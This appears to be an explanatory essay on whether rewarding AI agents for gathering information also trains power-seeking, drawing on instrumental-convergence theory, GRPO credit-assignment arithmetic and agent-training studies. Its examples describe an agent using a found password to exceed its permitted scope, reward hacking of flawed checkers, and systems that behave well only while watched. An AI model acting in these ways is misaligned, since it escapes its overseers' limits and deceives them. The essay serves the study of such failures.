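# Whether rewarding AI agents for gathering information also trains them to seek power

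## What are context-gathering and power-seeking, and what would it mean for them to differ in kind?

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a shell (which runs typed commands), a browser or a search engine. Developers train agents on many tasks that can't be done well without first finding something out, such as which file contains a bug, what a customer ordered or what a manual says. Since before such agents existed, researchers have argued that gaining power would be useful to an AI system with almost any goal. Information is useful for almost any goal too, so an agent that learns to gather it could be learning either a harmless skill or a form of power-seeking.

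Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug in its billing software that puts the wrong tax on invoices. The agent lists the project's folders, opens ten files and runs the existing tests. It finds the password to the customer database in the fourth file, a settings file, and the faulty line in the ninth. It corrects the line, reruns the tests and stops when they pass. The agent never uses the password, but the password is now in the running record of instructions, commands and results that the model uses to work out its next step.

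One such attempt, from the first instruction to the final score, is called an episode. In reinforcement learning, developers put a model through many episodes, score each one, and adjust the model to make its behaviour in the high-scoring episodes more likely. Often the score is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result (here, whether the tests pass). So in this episode, opening the fourth file gets the same credit as opening the ninth, although only one of them helped.

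Context-gathering means actions whose immediate purpose is to learn something, such as reading a file, searching or running a test. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about many different outcomes, because that ability is useful for further ends. An action can be both. For example, an agent that opens a settings file to look for the tax rate is gathering context, while one that opens it to look for passwords because they are often useful is also seeking power, even though the logs of the two sessions would look identical.

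The password is also an awkward case because it is a credential, meaning something such as a key or token that gives access to whoever holds it. Knowing a credential is nearly the same as being able to do something new, which isn't true of most facts.

### Where the classic arguments put information

The worry about power rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Omohundro (2008) gave an early statement of this claim in *The Basic AI Drives*, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He predicted that goal-seeking systems will try to model their own workings, improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals from damage, acquire resources, and use those resources efficiently. His standard example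 is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if nobody programmed it to fear death.

Information enters Omohundro's argument through self-improvement and through resource acquisition. In the talk that went with the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he reasoned that a system which changes its own software changes its whole future, so it will want to understand itself in detail first. This is prudent, but it serves a drive he considers dangerous. His position on resources is less settled. The talk names the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and leaves out information. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, included information in the passage on acquiring resources, where he wrote that systems will get it by "trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors".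 Of these methods, trading and using better sensors are legitimate. In the same essay, the chess robot wants money partly to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it seeks a resource in order to get information.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that some intermediate aims would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He mentions information in one sentence under cognitive enhancement, writing that agents "will tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information". He discusses resources separately, as physical and computational.

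A footnote to that sentence supplies the formal idea, the value of information: how much an agent's expected result improves if it learns something before it chooses. In symbols, if the agent picks an action *a* with uncertain payoff *u*, and could first observe some fact *x*, then

value of *x* = E[ max over *a* of E(*u* given *a* and *x*) ] − max over *a* of E(*u* given *a*)

where E stands for the average over what the agent does not know. Suppose the faulty tax line is equally likely to be in any of the ten files and the agent may edit only one. Editing blind works one time in ten. If the agent would recognise the fault on sight, reading everything first works every time, so the reading is worth 0.9 of a successful fix. The password contributes nothing to that 0.9, because knowing it doesn't change which line the agent should edit. Bostrom draws both general consequences: in this model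 information is never worth less than zero, and information that will never affect any decision is worth exactly zero.

He also notes limits to this. Acquiring and keeping knowledge takes time, effort and storage, and an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. His example is the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. The formula also assumes that other agents can't see into this one. That assumption matters for any supervised AI agent, because a supervisor who sees it reading password files may shut it down, leaving it worse off for having read them.

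In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) points out that neither of these founding texts uses the word "power" much. In his view, an agent plainly becomes more powerful, in the sense of being better able to get what it wants, when it gains resources, learns something or improves its own thinking. This notion of power is broad enough to cover both an agent that now knows which line to edit and one that now controls the customer database. Under it, context-gathering doesn't seem to differ in kind from power-seeking, since anything an agent learns that serves its goals adds to its power. Several theorems support the claim that power is a convergent goal, but critics such as Gallow and Thorstad dispute it.

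### What counts as seeking power

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines power-seeking broadly, as a tendency to keep options open and gather resources that serve whatever goals the system has. In its example, a system that runs a company's supply chain need not "want" power in any human sense; it does these things because they are effective ways to run a supply chain. The definition doesn't depend on permission, so a system that builds up spare warehouse capacity on its manager's orders fits it as well as one that does so without the manager's knowledge.

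In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) tries to pick out the dangerous cases by defining misaligned power-seeking as "active efforts by an AI system to gain and maintain power" in ways its designers did not intend, where the efforts arise from problems with the system's objectives. He imagines a system that should send electricity to two towns but, during certain storms, supplies only one. This system is misaligned and may do serious harm, but it doesn't meet the definition because it isn't trying to gain power. It would if it hacked into other computers to work out better ways of supplying the one town, or resisted being taken off the grid.

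Carlsmith adds that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name, since having more options makes it more likely that a good one is within reach. His examples include breaking out of a contained environment, making backup copies and gaining unauthorized "sources of information". In the last example, it matters that the access is unauthorized. Nothing in Carlsmith's account implies that the agent that read ten files to fix a tax bug was seeking misaligned power, even though it came away with a password. It would have come much closer if it had looked for a way into files that the company had closed to it.

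### Two views of the habit

One argument for seeing context-gathering as plain competence is that agents make mistakes without it. An agent that corrects the tax line without checking what else depends on it may break the payroll, and one that doesn't look for a note saying "do not run this against live data" may run a job on live data. An agent also often has to read to learn the scope of its job, meaning the systems, data and actions that the people in charge have permitted. Asking is context-gathering too. Carlsmith observes that a fully aligned system need not share all its designers' values, since it could respond to an unexpected input by shutting itself down or asking a human for guidance. He also describes Paul Christiano's idea that a well-behaved system acts on a hypothesis about what its user wants. The system needs good evidence to form a good hypothesis.

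On this view, the habit of gathering context also limits itself. If information that changes no decision has no value and reading takes time, a competent agent stops reading once it knows what to edit. Trying to train the habit away would produce an agent that acts just as often but knows less about the consequences.

The opposing view is that acquiring any other resource depends on information. An agent has to find out that a server exists before it can take it over, and Omohundro derives an "exploration drive" from the need to search for further resources. Diminishing returns don't reliably stop an agent from gathering information, either. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it can keep counting them and testing whether they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty, but as long as the agent has nothing better to do, it goes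 on checking and acquiring the resources that checking requires. Its goal is small and it has no desire to dominate, but it expands because it wants to be sure. It would stop if each check used enough time or computing power that it valued, but a check may use very little of either for software that can open a file in a fraction of a second.

Information about supervisors is especially important to this argument. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes trained systems with misaligned goals that behave well only as long as they predict that humans would penalize them for behaving badly. To predict this, a system needs to know who is watching, what they check, and when training has ended and real use has begun. A system like this would be better at choosing when to misbehave if it were good at gathering information.

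Some experimental evidence suggests that rewarding results alone can teach an agent to acquire things. Carlsmith describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated players learned hide-and-seek. Hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and seekers for seeing them, with no reward for handling the blocks and ramps around them. The hiders still learned to lock the blocks into walls, and later to take the ramps before the seekers could use them, because controlling these objects improved their score. Carlsmith notes that the world was very simple, that it isn't clear how much planning the players did, and that the experimenters weren't trying to discourage this behavior and seem to have designed the set-up to see whether tool use would emerge. The experiment shows that outcome reward can produce resource-grabbing when controlling resources improves the score, but not how far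 the same holds for reading files in training where developers do try to discourage abuse.

### Three things "differ in kind" could mean

In much of the argument between these views, people mean different things by "different in kind", which can refer to the incentives, the trained model, or the rules.

The incentives to gather information and to seek power may differ in structure. In the formula for the value of information, the set of available actions is fixed, and learning only helps the agent choose the best of them. On Carlsmith's options reading, power enlarges that set. If this contrast holds, it should be possible to describe situations in which an agent has a reason to learn but not to take control. The password example is an obvious problem for the contrast, because reading the password lets the agent do something new. Whether the incentives differ in this way is a theoretical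 question, and the answer would apply to any rational agent, however it was made.

A disposition is a trained model's stable tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. The question here is whether a model has one disposition that covers both context-gathering and power-seeking, or two that can vary separately. Incentives don't decide this, because training can produce a model that ignores some of them. Carlsmith allows that training, which will presumably punish any power-seeking that people can see, might instil habits of thought that steer away from such plans altogether. He suspects this would be "a delicate dance", since the system would have to consistently pass over plans it was well able to recognise as useful. He also mentions that a model might instead come to value power for its own sake, because power went along with good performance in training. The same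 could happen with information. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* claims outright that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking, but it bases this on an argument about future systems, not a measurement. The natural test is to strengthen one tendency in a real model and see whether the other changes too.

The third possible difference is permission. Perhaps context-gathering is the looking that the people in charge have allowed, and exploring becomes reconnaissance when it goes beyond that. Carlsmith's definition leans this way, since it defines misaligned power-seeking partly by what the designers intended. He also notes that systems with unproblematic objectives will still have incentives to seek power, but that their objectives can specify which forms are acceptable. This is the most practical way to draw the line, but it only works if somebody has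 set the rules, and the company with the tax bug probably never told its agent which of the ten files it could open.

An answer in one of these senses doesn't settle the others. If the company had put the settings file off limits, opening it would be a breach rather than routine, even though it would take the same command, help the repair just as much, and quite possibly come from the same habit. If the company gave the agent a budget and told it to rent whatever servers the job needs, renting them would be power-seeking by the broad definition, because the agent would be acquiring resources, but the company would have approved all of it.

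Gathering information and seeking power can also be linked in an agent's incentives but separate in its dispositions, or the reverse. Developers might penalize an agent in training every time it uses a password it has come across, but never for reading one. The password would be just as useful for goals outside the task, but the model could become ready to read passwords and reluctant to use them. Conversely, even if theorists prove that wanting to know and wanting to control are quite different, a model may have learned both as one habit if the episodes that rewarded it for looking also rewarded it for using whatever access it found.

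## How does training come to reward an agent for looking around?

An agent trained on an outcome reward learns to read more because episodes in which it read tended to score better. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to train agents like this. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) applied it to a language model for solving mathematics problems. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, call methods of this type the dominant approach to training agents.

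### How one score reaches every step

GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with each other. Suppose the group has eight episodes, and an episode scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. The method gives each episode an advantage:

advantage = (reward of the episode − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. A positive advantage means the episode did better than the group's average. GRPO then assigns the episode's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote during it. It adjusts the model so that tokens from above-average episodes become more likely in similar circumstances, and those from below-average episodes less likely. An agent's commands are made of tokens too, so the command that opened a file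 gets the same advantage as the edit that fixed the bug.

In the billing example, the agent has to fix software that puts the wrong tax on invoices. In four of the eight episodes it reads a file about tax rates before editing anything, and three of these succeed. In the other four it edits straight away, and one succeeds through a lucky guess. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each success therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each failure has (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. The average advantage is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = +0.5 for the episodes where the agent reads first and (1 − 1 − 1 − 1) / 4 = −0.5 for the others. The update therefore makes reading first more likely, although nobody wrote a rule about reading or checked whether the agent did it.

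This method assigns credit crudely. The failed episode in which the agent read counts against reading, and the lucky guess counts in favour of guessing. Training favours reading only because reading accompanied success more often. Useless steps, such as opening the settings file, also get credit when an episode succeeds. That credit should cancel out over many groups, provided that the agent sometimes leaves the settings file closed and does just as well.

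In *Search-R1* (2025), Jin, Zeng and colleagues found the effect in a real training run. They gave language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and rewarded them only when the final answer exactly matched the correct one. As training went on, the 7-billion-parameter model searched more often per question, and it ended up answering 43.1% of questions correctly, averaged over seven sets of questions. A model of the same size got 30.4% when it was simply given search results along with the question, and 27.6% after reinforcement learning without a search engine. Most of their runs used PPO, an older method that compares each score with a learned prediction rather than a group average, so the effect doesn't depend on the details of GRPO.

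They also left the retrieved text out of the update, so training reinforced the model's reasoning and searches without teaching it to reproduce the passages that came back. When they included the retrieved text, the average fell to 34.3%. Searching was harmless in this experiment, because the instructions told the model it could search without limit and the old copy of Wikipedia contained nothing it wasn't allowed to see.

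### When the only success breaks the rules

Now suppose the developers forget to include a table of tax rates that a task's tests need, so no permitted action can make the tests pass. The agent fails in the first seven episodes. In the eighth, it uses the password from the settings file to copy the table from the live customer database, which is outside its scope, and the tests pass.

The mean reward is now 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful episode has an advantage of about 2.65, compared with 1 for a success in the first group. Some developers don't divide by the standard deviation, a change that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed under the name Dr. GRPO. The two advantages are then 0.875 and 0.5.

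| | Ordinary task | Broken task |
|---|---|---|
| Successes out of eight | 4 | 1 |
| Advantage of a success | +1 | +2.65 |
| Advantage of a failure | −1 | −0.38 |
| Advantage of a success, without the division | +0.5 | +0.875 |

This calculation uses only the eight scores and ignores scope, so the update is the same whether the agent passed by reading the right file or by using a database it should have stayed out of. A rare success also gets a larger advantage than a common one, with or without the division. With the division, the one episode that used the password has a larger advantage than the four reading episodes combined, whose advantages total only 2.

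A group with only one success doesn't produce a larger update overall, though. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for right-or-wrong rewards the size of a GRPO update scales with the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With *k* successes among *G* episodes, this is √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*, or 0.33 for one success in eight and 0.5 for four in eight. The evenly split group produces a larger total update, but the positive part is divided among four successes that may have little in common, while in the broken task all of it goes to one episode.

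If all eight episodes in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the agent goes outside its scope and succeeds in one attempt out of a hundred, this will happen in about 92% of the groups on the broken task. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which also used groups of eight, reports that the hardest prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 updates per run, against 5.26 for easy prompts. When the hardest prompts did contribute, the division scaled them up by only about 17% more than easy ones. That figure somewhat understates the extra weight on rare successes, because the division also scales up lopsided groups on easy prompts, with seven successes and one failure. Still, the results suggest that how often an agent stumbles on a forbidden success matters more than how much the formula magnifies it.

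Developers can raise that frequency without meaning to. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes experiments in which small models had to learn to switch to a hammer to open certain chests. Whether they learned this depended on the number of groups in which at least one attempt used the hammer and won. Each repeat of a problem created a new group, and so another chance of such a win. By the same reasoning, a hundred groups on the broken billing task would include about eight in which the agent got in through the database, and each of these would make the next one more likely.

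Leaving out the division isn't much of a safeguard, since the episode that used the password still has the highest advantage in its group. It may have little other effect either. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that in short runs on school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model, the Dr. GRPO version improved accuracy by at most 0.018, about as much as changing the random seed.

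*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) provides direct evidence that GRPO reinforces exploiting loopholes. The experimenters trained models in environments with deliberate flaws, such as a biased checker, until the reward was higher than in a clean environment. The models learned to exploit the flaw and lost much of their ability to reason through the problem. Because the experimenters stopped only once the exploit appeared, the result doesn't show how often it would appear by accident. But the basic situation isn't limited to planted flaws, since OpenAI has recorded its own agents probing during training by sending inputs to find out what a system will allow.

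### Rewarding the search itself

Some developers reward searching directly instead of relying on an outcome reward to encourage it. Wang and colleagues did so because, on hard questions, every attempt in a group often fails. After each turn, their training program calculates how likely the model is to produce the correct answer, and the reward for the turn is the change in that probability. If reading a web page raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is 0.3. If the next page misleads the model and the probability drops to 0.4, the reward is −0.1. The last turn gets the usual reward for the final answer.

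Wang and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on seven question sets from 51.9 under GRPO to 58.7, allowing up to ten turns per question. The score measures how much the words of the answer overlap with those of the correct one. A 3-billion-parameter model gained more, from 32.3 to 47.6, which they attribute to every attempt in a group failing more often with the smaller model. When they rewarded only the information gain and ignored the final answer, the larger model still reached 52.8, slightly above its score under ordinary GRPO.

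This reward resembles the value of information, except that it depends on the correct answer rather than on what the agent decides to do. It's also more selective than an outcome reward. If the task is to name the capital of Peru, seeing a customer database password earns nothing on that turn because it doesn't make the model more likely to answer correctly. However, each turn's advantage includes the advantages of all later turns, so a pointless look early in a successful episode can still get credit for a useful one later.

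The method only works when somebody already knows the answer. *InfoPO* (2026) avoids this requirement by rewarding a turn according to how much its result changes what the agent does next. The training program compares the probability of the agent's next action with and without that result. This reward seems riskier. An agent that finds a password and immediately tries it would score very well, because it wouldn't have taken that action otherwise. *InfoPO* combines this reward with an outcome reward, and in its experiments high information gain was concentrated on steps relevant to the task. It is unclear whether that would hold in an environment where the agent could find passwords.

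In coding, developers have trained separate models just to find the right files. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2025) write in *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* that their company, Cognition, did this because its coding agents often spent more than 60% of their first turn retrieving context. SWE-grep returns a list of files and line ranges, and its reward measures how well the list matches the correct one. It has four turns and can run up to eight searches or file reads at once in each. During training, it made more and more of these calls, though the reward did not include the number of calls.

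Pan and colleagues found that some of this extra looking was wasted. Small models quickly learned to make the maximum number of calls at once, but many of the calls were useless, such as repeats of the same search. They had to rescale the advantages so that a model would first learn to use a small number of calls well. So a model can learn to look more often before it learns to look for the right thing, even when the reward is specifically for finding it.

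The training of a similar model shows how one agent's habits can get into another's reward. To train CodeGrep, a file-finding model with 14 billion parameters, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026, *CodeGrep*) needed to know which files were relevant to each bug. The files changed in the real fix didn't include those a programmer would need to read but not edit. So the researchers went through 67,074 recorded episodes of earlier agents and counted a file as relevant if an agent had opened it and then reasoned about its contents in a way that a language model judged relevant. If those agents habitually opened settings files and discussed them at length, some of those files could pass this filter, and CodeGrep could be rewarded for finding them. The researchers also excluded documentation such as README files. That makes sense for finding bugs, but documentation is where a project's owners might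 say what an agent mustn't touch.

### What limits the habit

Chen and colleagues found that a 30-billion-parameter coding agent used an average of 631,000 tokens and 23 rounds of action for each bug it fixed. It spent much of this searching for and viewing files. When CodeGrep found the files first, the agent used 514,000 tokens and 19.6 rounds, and the share of bugs it fixed rose slightly, from 25.8% to 27.0%.

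Irrelevant information can also make an agent perform worse. A language model works from a limited stretch of text, its context, and everything an agent reads takes up room there and competes with the parts that matter. When Chen and colleagues used an ordinary keyword search to suggest files, only 37.5% of the suggestions were relevant on their test set. With these suggestions, the agent fixed fewer bugs than it did with none, and used 21% more tokens on the ones it did fix.

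For this reason, both file-finding models have a reward that punishes false alarms more than omissions. The formula for such a score, with precision *P* (the share of returned files that are relevant) and recall *R* (the share of relevant files that the model returned), is

score = 1.25 × *P* × *R* / (0.25 × *P* + *R*)

Suppose a bug involves two files. A model that returns only one of them has *P* = 1 and *R* = 0.5, and scores 0.83. A model that returns both along with eight irrelevant files has *P* = 0.2 and *R* = 1, and scores 0.24. This gives the model a strong incentive to be selective about which files it returns, but not about which files it opens. It can open all ten without lowering its score, as long as it returns only the right ones.

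Developers therefore add other limits, such as a cap on the number of turns, as in *Search-R1*, SWE-grep and Wang and colleagues' method, or on the length of an episode. Chen and colleagues first tried reducing the reward when CodeGrep made more than four calls per turn on average, but this made training less stable. They moved the adjustment for calls from the reward to the advantage, and later stopped rewarding the model for exact line numbers, which the coding agent couldn't use. Over these versions, the average number of turns fell from 3.8 to 2.3 while precision went up. So whether training produces an agent that looks around more depends on what else the developers reward.

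Under a plain outcome reward, using extra tokens doesn't lower the agent's score, though the developer pays for them. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that a coding model learned in training to work through more turns on hard problems, and that the company's staff then saw it overthinking and checking its work excessively. This is a mild version of the behavior of Bostrom's paperclip-maker, which keeps counting its paperclips because it isn't penalized for it.

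The original GRPO formula may even encourage long failures. It averages the loss over the tokens in each episode, so a failure that follows a lot of reading gets a smaller penalty per token than a quick one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that wrong answers became substantially shorter without this averaging, though its experiments used math problems and no tools.

Penalties like these discourage an agent from reading a hundred files when ten would do, but they have very little effect on whether it reads a password, because a password might be only twelve characters long.

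### What does a reward strengthen?

The arithmetic of the training update determines which actions become more likely, but not how far that change will generalise. For example, an agent that succeeded once by using a password might learn something specific to tax tables or something general about getting past obstacles.

The researcher Alex Turner offers one account in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and that people are wrong to think of it as something the trained system will want. He imagines a person training an AI to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button whenever it does so. The presses strengthen the AI's ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to pick it up. They don't automatically make it want the button, because thoughts about the button played no part in its earlier successes. Shard theory,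 which Turner developed with Quintin Pope and others, builds on this idea. It holds that an agent's values are a collection of such tendencies, each tied to the kinds of situation in which reward built it up.

In the corrected version of his essay, Turner describes reward as making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. He originally wrote that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and people often summarise the theory that way, but in his November 2022 correction he wrote that this "is not true in general". The corrected description fits GRPO better, because GRPO raises the probability of the tokens in a successful episode and has no separate step for working out which computation produced them.

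What the agent learns then depends on which situations the network treats as similar. Turner suspects that updates tend to follow concepts the system already has. For example, someone who already runs away from wolves and is then frightened by a bear may learn to run away from large furry animals in general. A language model's pretraining includes a lot of text about debugging, workarounds and break-ins, so it already has many general concepts that succeeding with a password could reinforce. But that is speculation, and Turner says he hasn't yet tried to analyse how starting from a pretrained language model changes his picture.

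The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection to Turner's main claim from the writer gwern, who argues that a broad range of reinforcement learning methods do produce systems that aim at reward. Turner limits his claim to one family of methods, which includes PPO, and expects capable agents to care about reward to some extent, but only secondarily. If gwern is right about the methods developers use for agents, information about how the scoring works would be worth seeking in every task, because it always helps to get a higher score.

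### "When unsure, read" and "when blocked, find a way in"

According to Turner, training could teach an agent either a narrow habit or a broad one. With the narrow habit, an agent that notices it doesn't know something looks in the places open to it and stops when it has found out. With the broad habit, an agent that meets an obstacle tries whatever might remove it, which could be another search, a different tool or somebody else's password.

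In the ordinary billing task, both habits lead the agent to read the file on tax rates. Success strengthens whichever habit the agent already has, so developers can't tell from the score which one they are training.

The narrow habit should do best when permitted reading is enough to solve every task. CodeGrep's training comes close to this. The model can search, list and read files but not change them, and the environment blocks reading outside the project's folder. Breaking in never succeeds, so training never rewards it. However, the model also learns nothing about what to do when a task is impossible within its scope. An agent that has never been rewarded for breaking in may still try it the first time it encounters a locked file and has the tools to get round the lock.

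Training on broken tasks favours a broad habit of persisting in the face of obstacles, especially if the tasks are of many kinds. Turner points out that training on a varied set of tasks reinforces what they have in common more often than what is specific to any one of them. If coding, web browsing and data analysis all include tasks that an agent can complete only by getting round an obstacle, training rewards persistence in all three, even though the details differ.

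Much of that persistence is good behaviour. A competent agent looks for another source when a download link is dead or a software package is missing, but it should usually stop or ask when it gets the message "permission denied". A scorer that checks only whether the tests pass will reward the agent equally for getting round either type of obstacle. For the agent to learn the difference, the training data has to include both types, with scores that depend on how the agent dealt with them.

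The hammer experiments suggest that the outcome could be hard to predict. When the models rarely tried the hammer at first, each training run ended with a model that used it everywhere or not at all. If the same holds for language models that get round access controls, two developers with the same data could end up with quite different agents. It is far from certain that it does, because the largest model in these experiments had 85 million parameters and using the hammer wasn't against any rule.

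Scoring the forbidden success as a failure isn't enough to correct the broken billing task. All eight episodes then have a reward of 0, so every advantage is zero, and training on the group neither encourages nor discourages using the password. If the developers instead penalize its use with a reward of −1, that episode has an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven have +0.38 each. They could also reward an agent that reports the missing table and stops. If one episode does this and earns 1 while the other seven earn 0, the honest report has an advantage of +2.65. But both corrections require the developers to notice that the agent used the password, because otherwise training rewards that episode as a success.

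## Is information the most widely useful resource an agent can acquire?

An ideally rational agent never expects to do worse by learning something for free, and free extra options never hurt it either. The lack of an equally general theorem about seeking power therefore doesn't show that information is the more universal goal. Information differs from other resources mainly in that it is easy to copy, is not used up, and helps agents find and use the others.

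### What a fact is worth

In 1966, the engineer Ronald Howard set out a theory of the value of information, in which the value of an observation is the most a decision-maker should pay to make it before choosing. If money and success are measured on the same scale and the agent is neutral about risk, this equals the improvement in expected result that Bostrom's formula measures. Decision theorists call the expected result of an action its expected utility, which is the average of how good its possible outcomes are for the agent, weighted by their probabilities.

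Suppose a fault in some billing software is in one of four files, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the agent may edit only one. With no other information, it should edit A, which gives it a 0.4 chance of success. If A and B are in one folder and C and D are in another, and an error log shows which folder contains the fault, the agent should edit the likelier file in that folder, A or C. Its chance of success is then 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so knowing the folder is worth 0.2. Knowing the exact file raises the chance from 0.4 to 1, so it is worth 0.6.

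For this task, reading can't be worth more than 0.6 in total. If the agent opens the files one by one, reading A is worth 0.3, because the agent edits A if the fault is there and B if it isn't. The option to read B next adds 0.2, and the option to read C after that adds 0.1. Opening D adds nothing, because a fault that isn't in A, B or C must be in D. Once the agent has found the fault, further reading is worth nothing.

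The same reading may still help with other tasks. An agent that noticed how file C converts currencies could use this in next week's job, if it keeps its notes between episodes. Judging how useful a fact is in general requires comparing its value across many tasks, so the choice of measure matters. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the increase in expected utility from the highest price worth paying for the information, and advises against using expected utility increase when attitudes to risk are important.

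### Why free information never hurts

The mathematician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. Ramsey had already proved the same point in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note published long after his death.

The proof is short. Write EU(*a*) for the expected utility of an action *a*, and P(*e*) for the probability that an observation has the result *e*. Let *a*\* be the agent's best action without the observation. The agent could make the observation, ignore the result and take *a*\* anyway. This would give it the same expected utility as before:

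Σ over *e* of P(*e*) × EU(*a*\* given *e*) = EU(*a*\*)

But the agent can use the result. For each *e*, it can take whichever action is now best, which is at least as good as *a*\*. Its expected utility with the observation is therefore at least EU(*a*\*), and strictly higher if there is any chance that the result will make a different action better.

Good's theorem concerns averages, so a true fact can still lead an agent to a worse result on a particular occasion. The proof also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, that it updates its beliefs by the standard rules of probability, and that looking is free and doesn't change anything the agent's success depends on. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". In the proof's opening formula, utility depends only on the action and the state of the world, so the formula leaves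 out any reward or punishment the agent receives for having looked.

Good's theorem compares an observation with no observation. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell compared two sources of information. He showed that source X is at least as valuable as source Y to every expected-utility maximiser, whatever its goals and prior beliefs, if and only if one could reproduce Y's results from X's by discarding detail or adding random noise. Knowing the file is better than knowing the folder in this sense, because anyone who knows the file can work out the folder.

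Many pairs of sources have no such ranking. Suppose that instead of the folder, the agent could learn whether the faulty file was changed last week, and that only A and C were changed then. It would edit A if the faulty file was changed and B if it wasn't, and succeed 70% of the time, so the date is worth more than the folder. But if the agent only has to notify the team that owns the right folder, the ranking reverses. With no information, it succeeds 70% of the time by notifying the owners of A and B. If it knows the folder, it always succeeds. Knowing the date doesn't help, because A is more likely than C and B is more likely than D, so the agent would notify the same team either way.

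### POWER, and what "most" goals favour

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and then proved when optimal agents tend to seek it. In their model, called a Markov decision process, an agent moves between a finite number of states by taking actions. A reward function *R* gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Their measure is

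POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ *V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*) ]

where *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, and E averages over the possible reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front stops the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

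The theorems concern a fork where the agent must choose between two sets of futures. Suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up, and that going left leads to one final state while going right lets it choose between two. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three final states. Going left is best in the two where the left state gets the 3, and going right is best in the other four. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if the futures on the right contain a relabelled copy of those on the left, then, under certain conditions on how the paths connect, going right is optimal for at least as many of the reassigned reward functions as going left. Going right also tends to lead to more POWER.

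"Most" refers to a count of the ways to swap rewards between states, and the result doesn't hold for every goal. For example, an agent rewarded only for being shut down should choose to be shut down. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment where seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions, because POWER is an average that a few very large gains can raise.

The agent in this model always knows which state it is in and what each action would do. It would gain nothing from opening a file, so the theorems don't directly cover information unless we count what an agent knows as part of its state. Turner and colleagues don't analyze agents that can see only part of their situation, which they leave to future work.

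### Is information more convergent than power?

Good's theorem covers all expected-utility maximisers, while the theorem about POWER covers most reward functions. This doesn't show that information is more widely useful than power, because the theorems make different comparisons. Good compares having a fact with not having it, all else equal, whereas the POWER theorem concerns a fork where the agent has to give up one set of futures to get the other.

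The difference between information and permission disappears when they are compared on equal terms. An agent that may edit two files can still choose to edit only one, so free extra permission never lowers its expected utility. An agent that can learn either the folder or the date, but not both, will choose according to its goal, as it does at the fork.

The four-file example also shows how information and power can replace each other. Suppose a needless edit does no harm and the company varies how many files the agent may edit.

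| Files the agent may edit | Success without reading | Success if it knows the file | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Permission to edit a second file and reading file A are each worth 0.3 to an agent that has read nothing. Knowing where the fault is doesn't help with the repair if the agent can edit no files or every file. Whether information or permission is more useful therefore depends on how much of each the agent already has.

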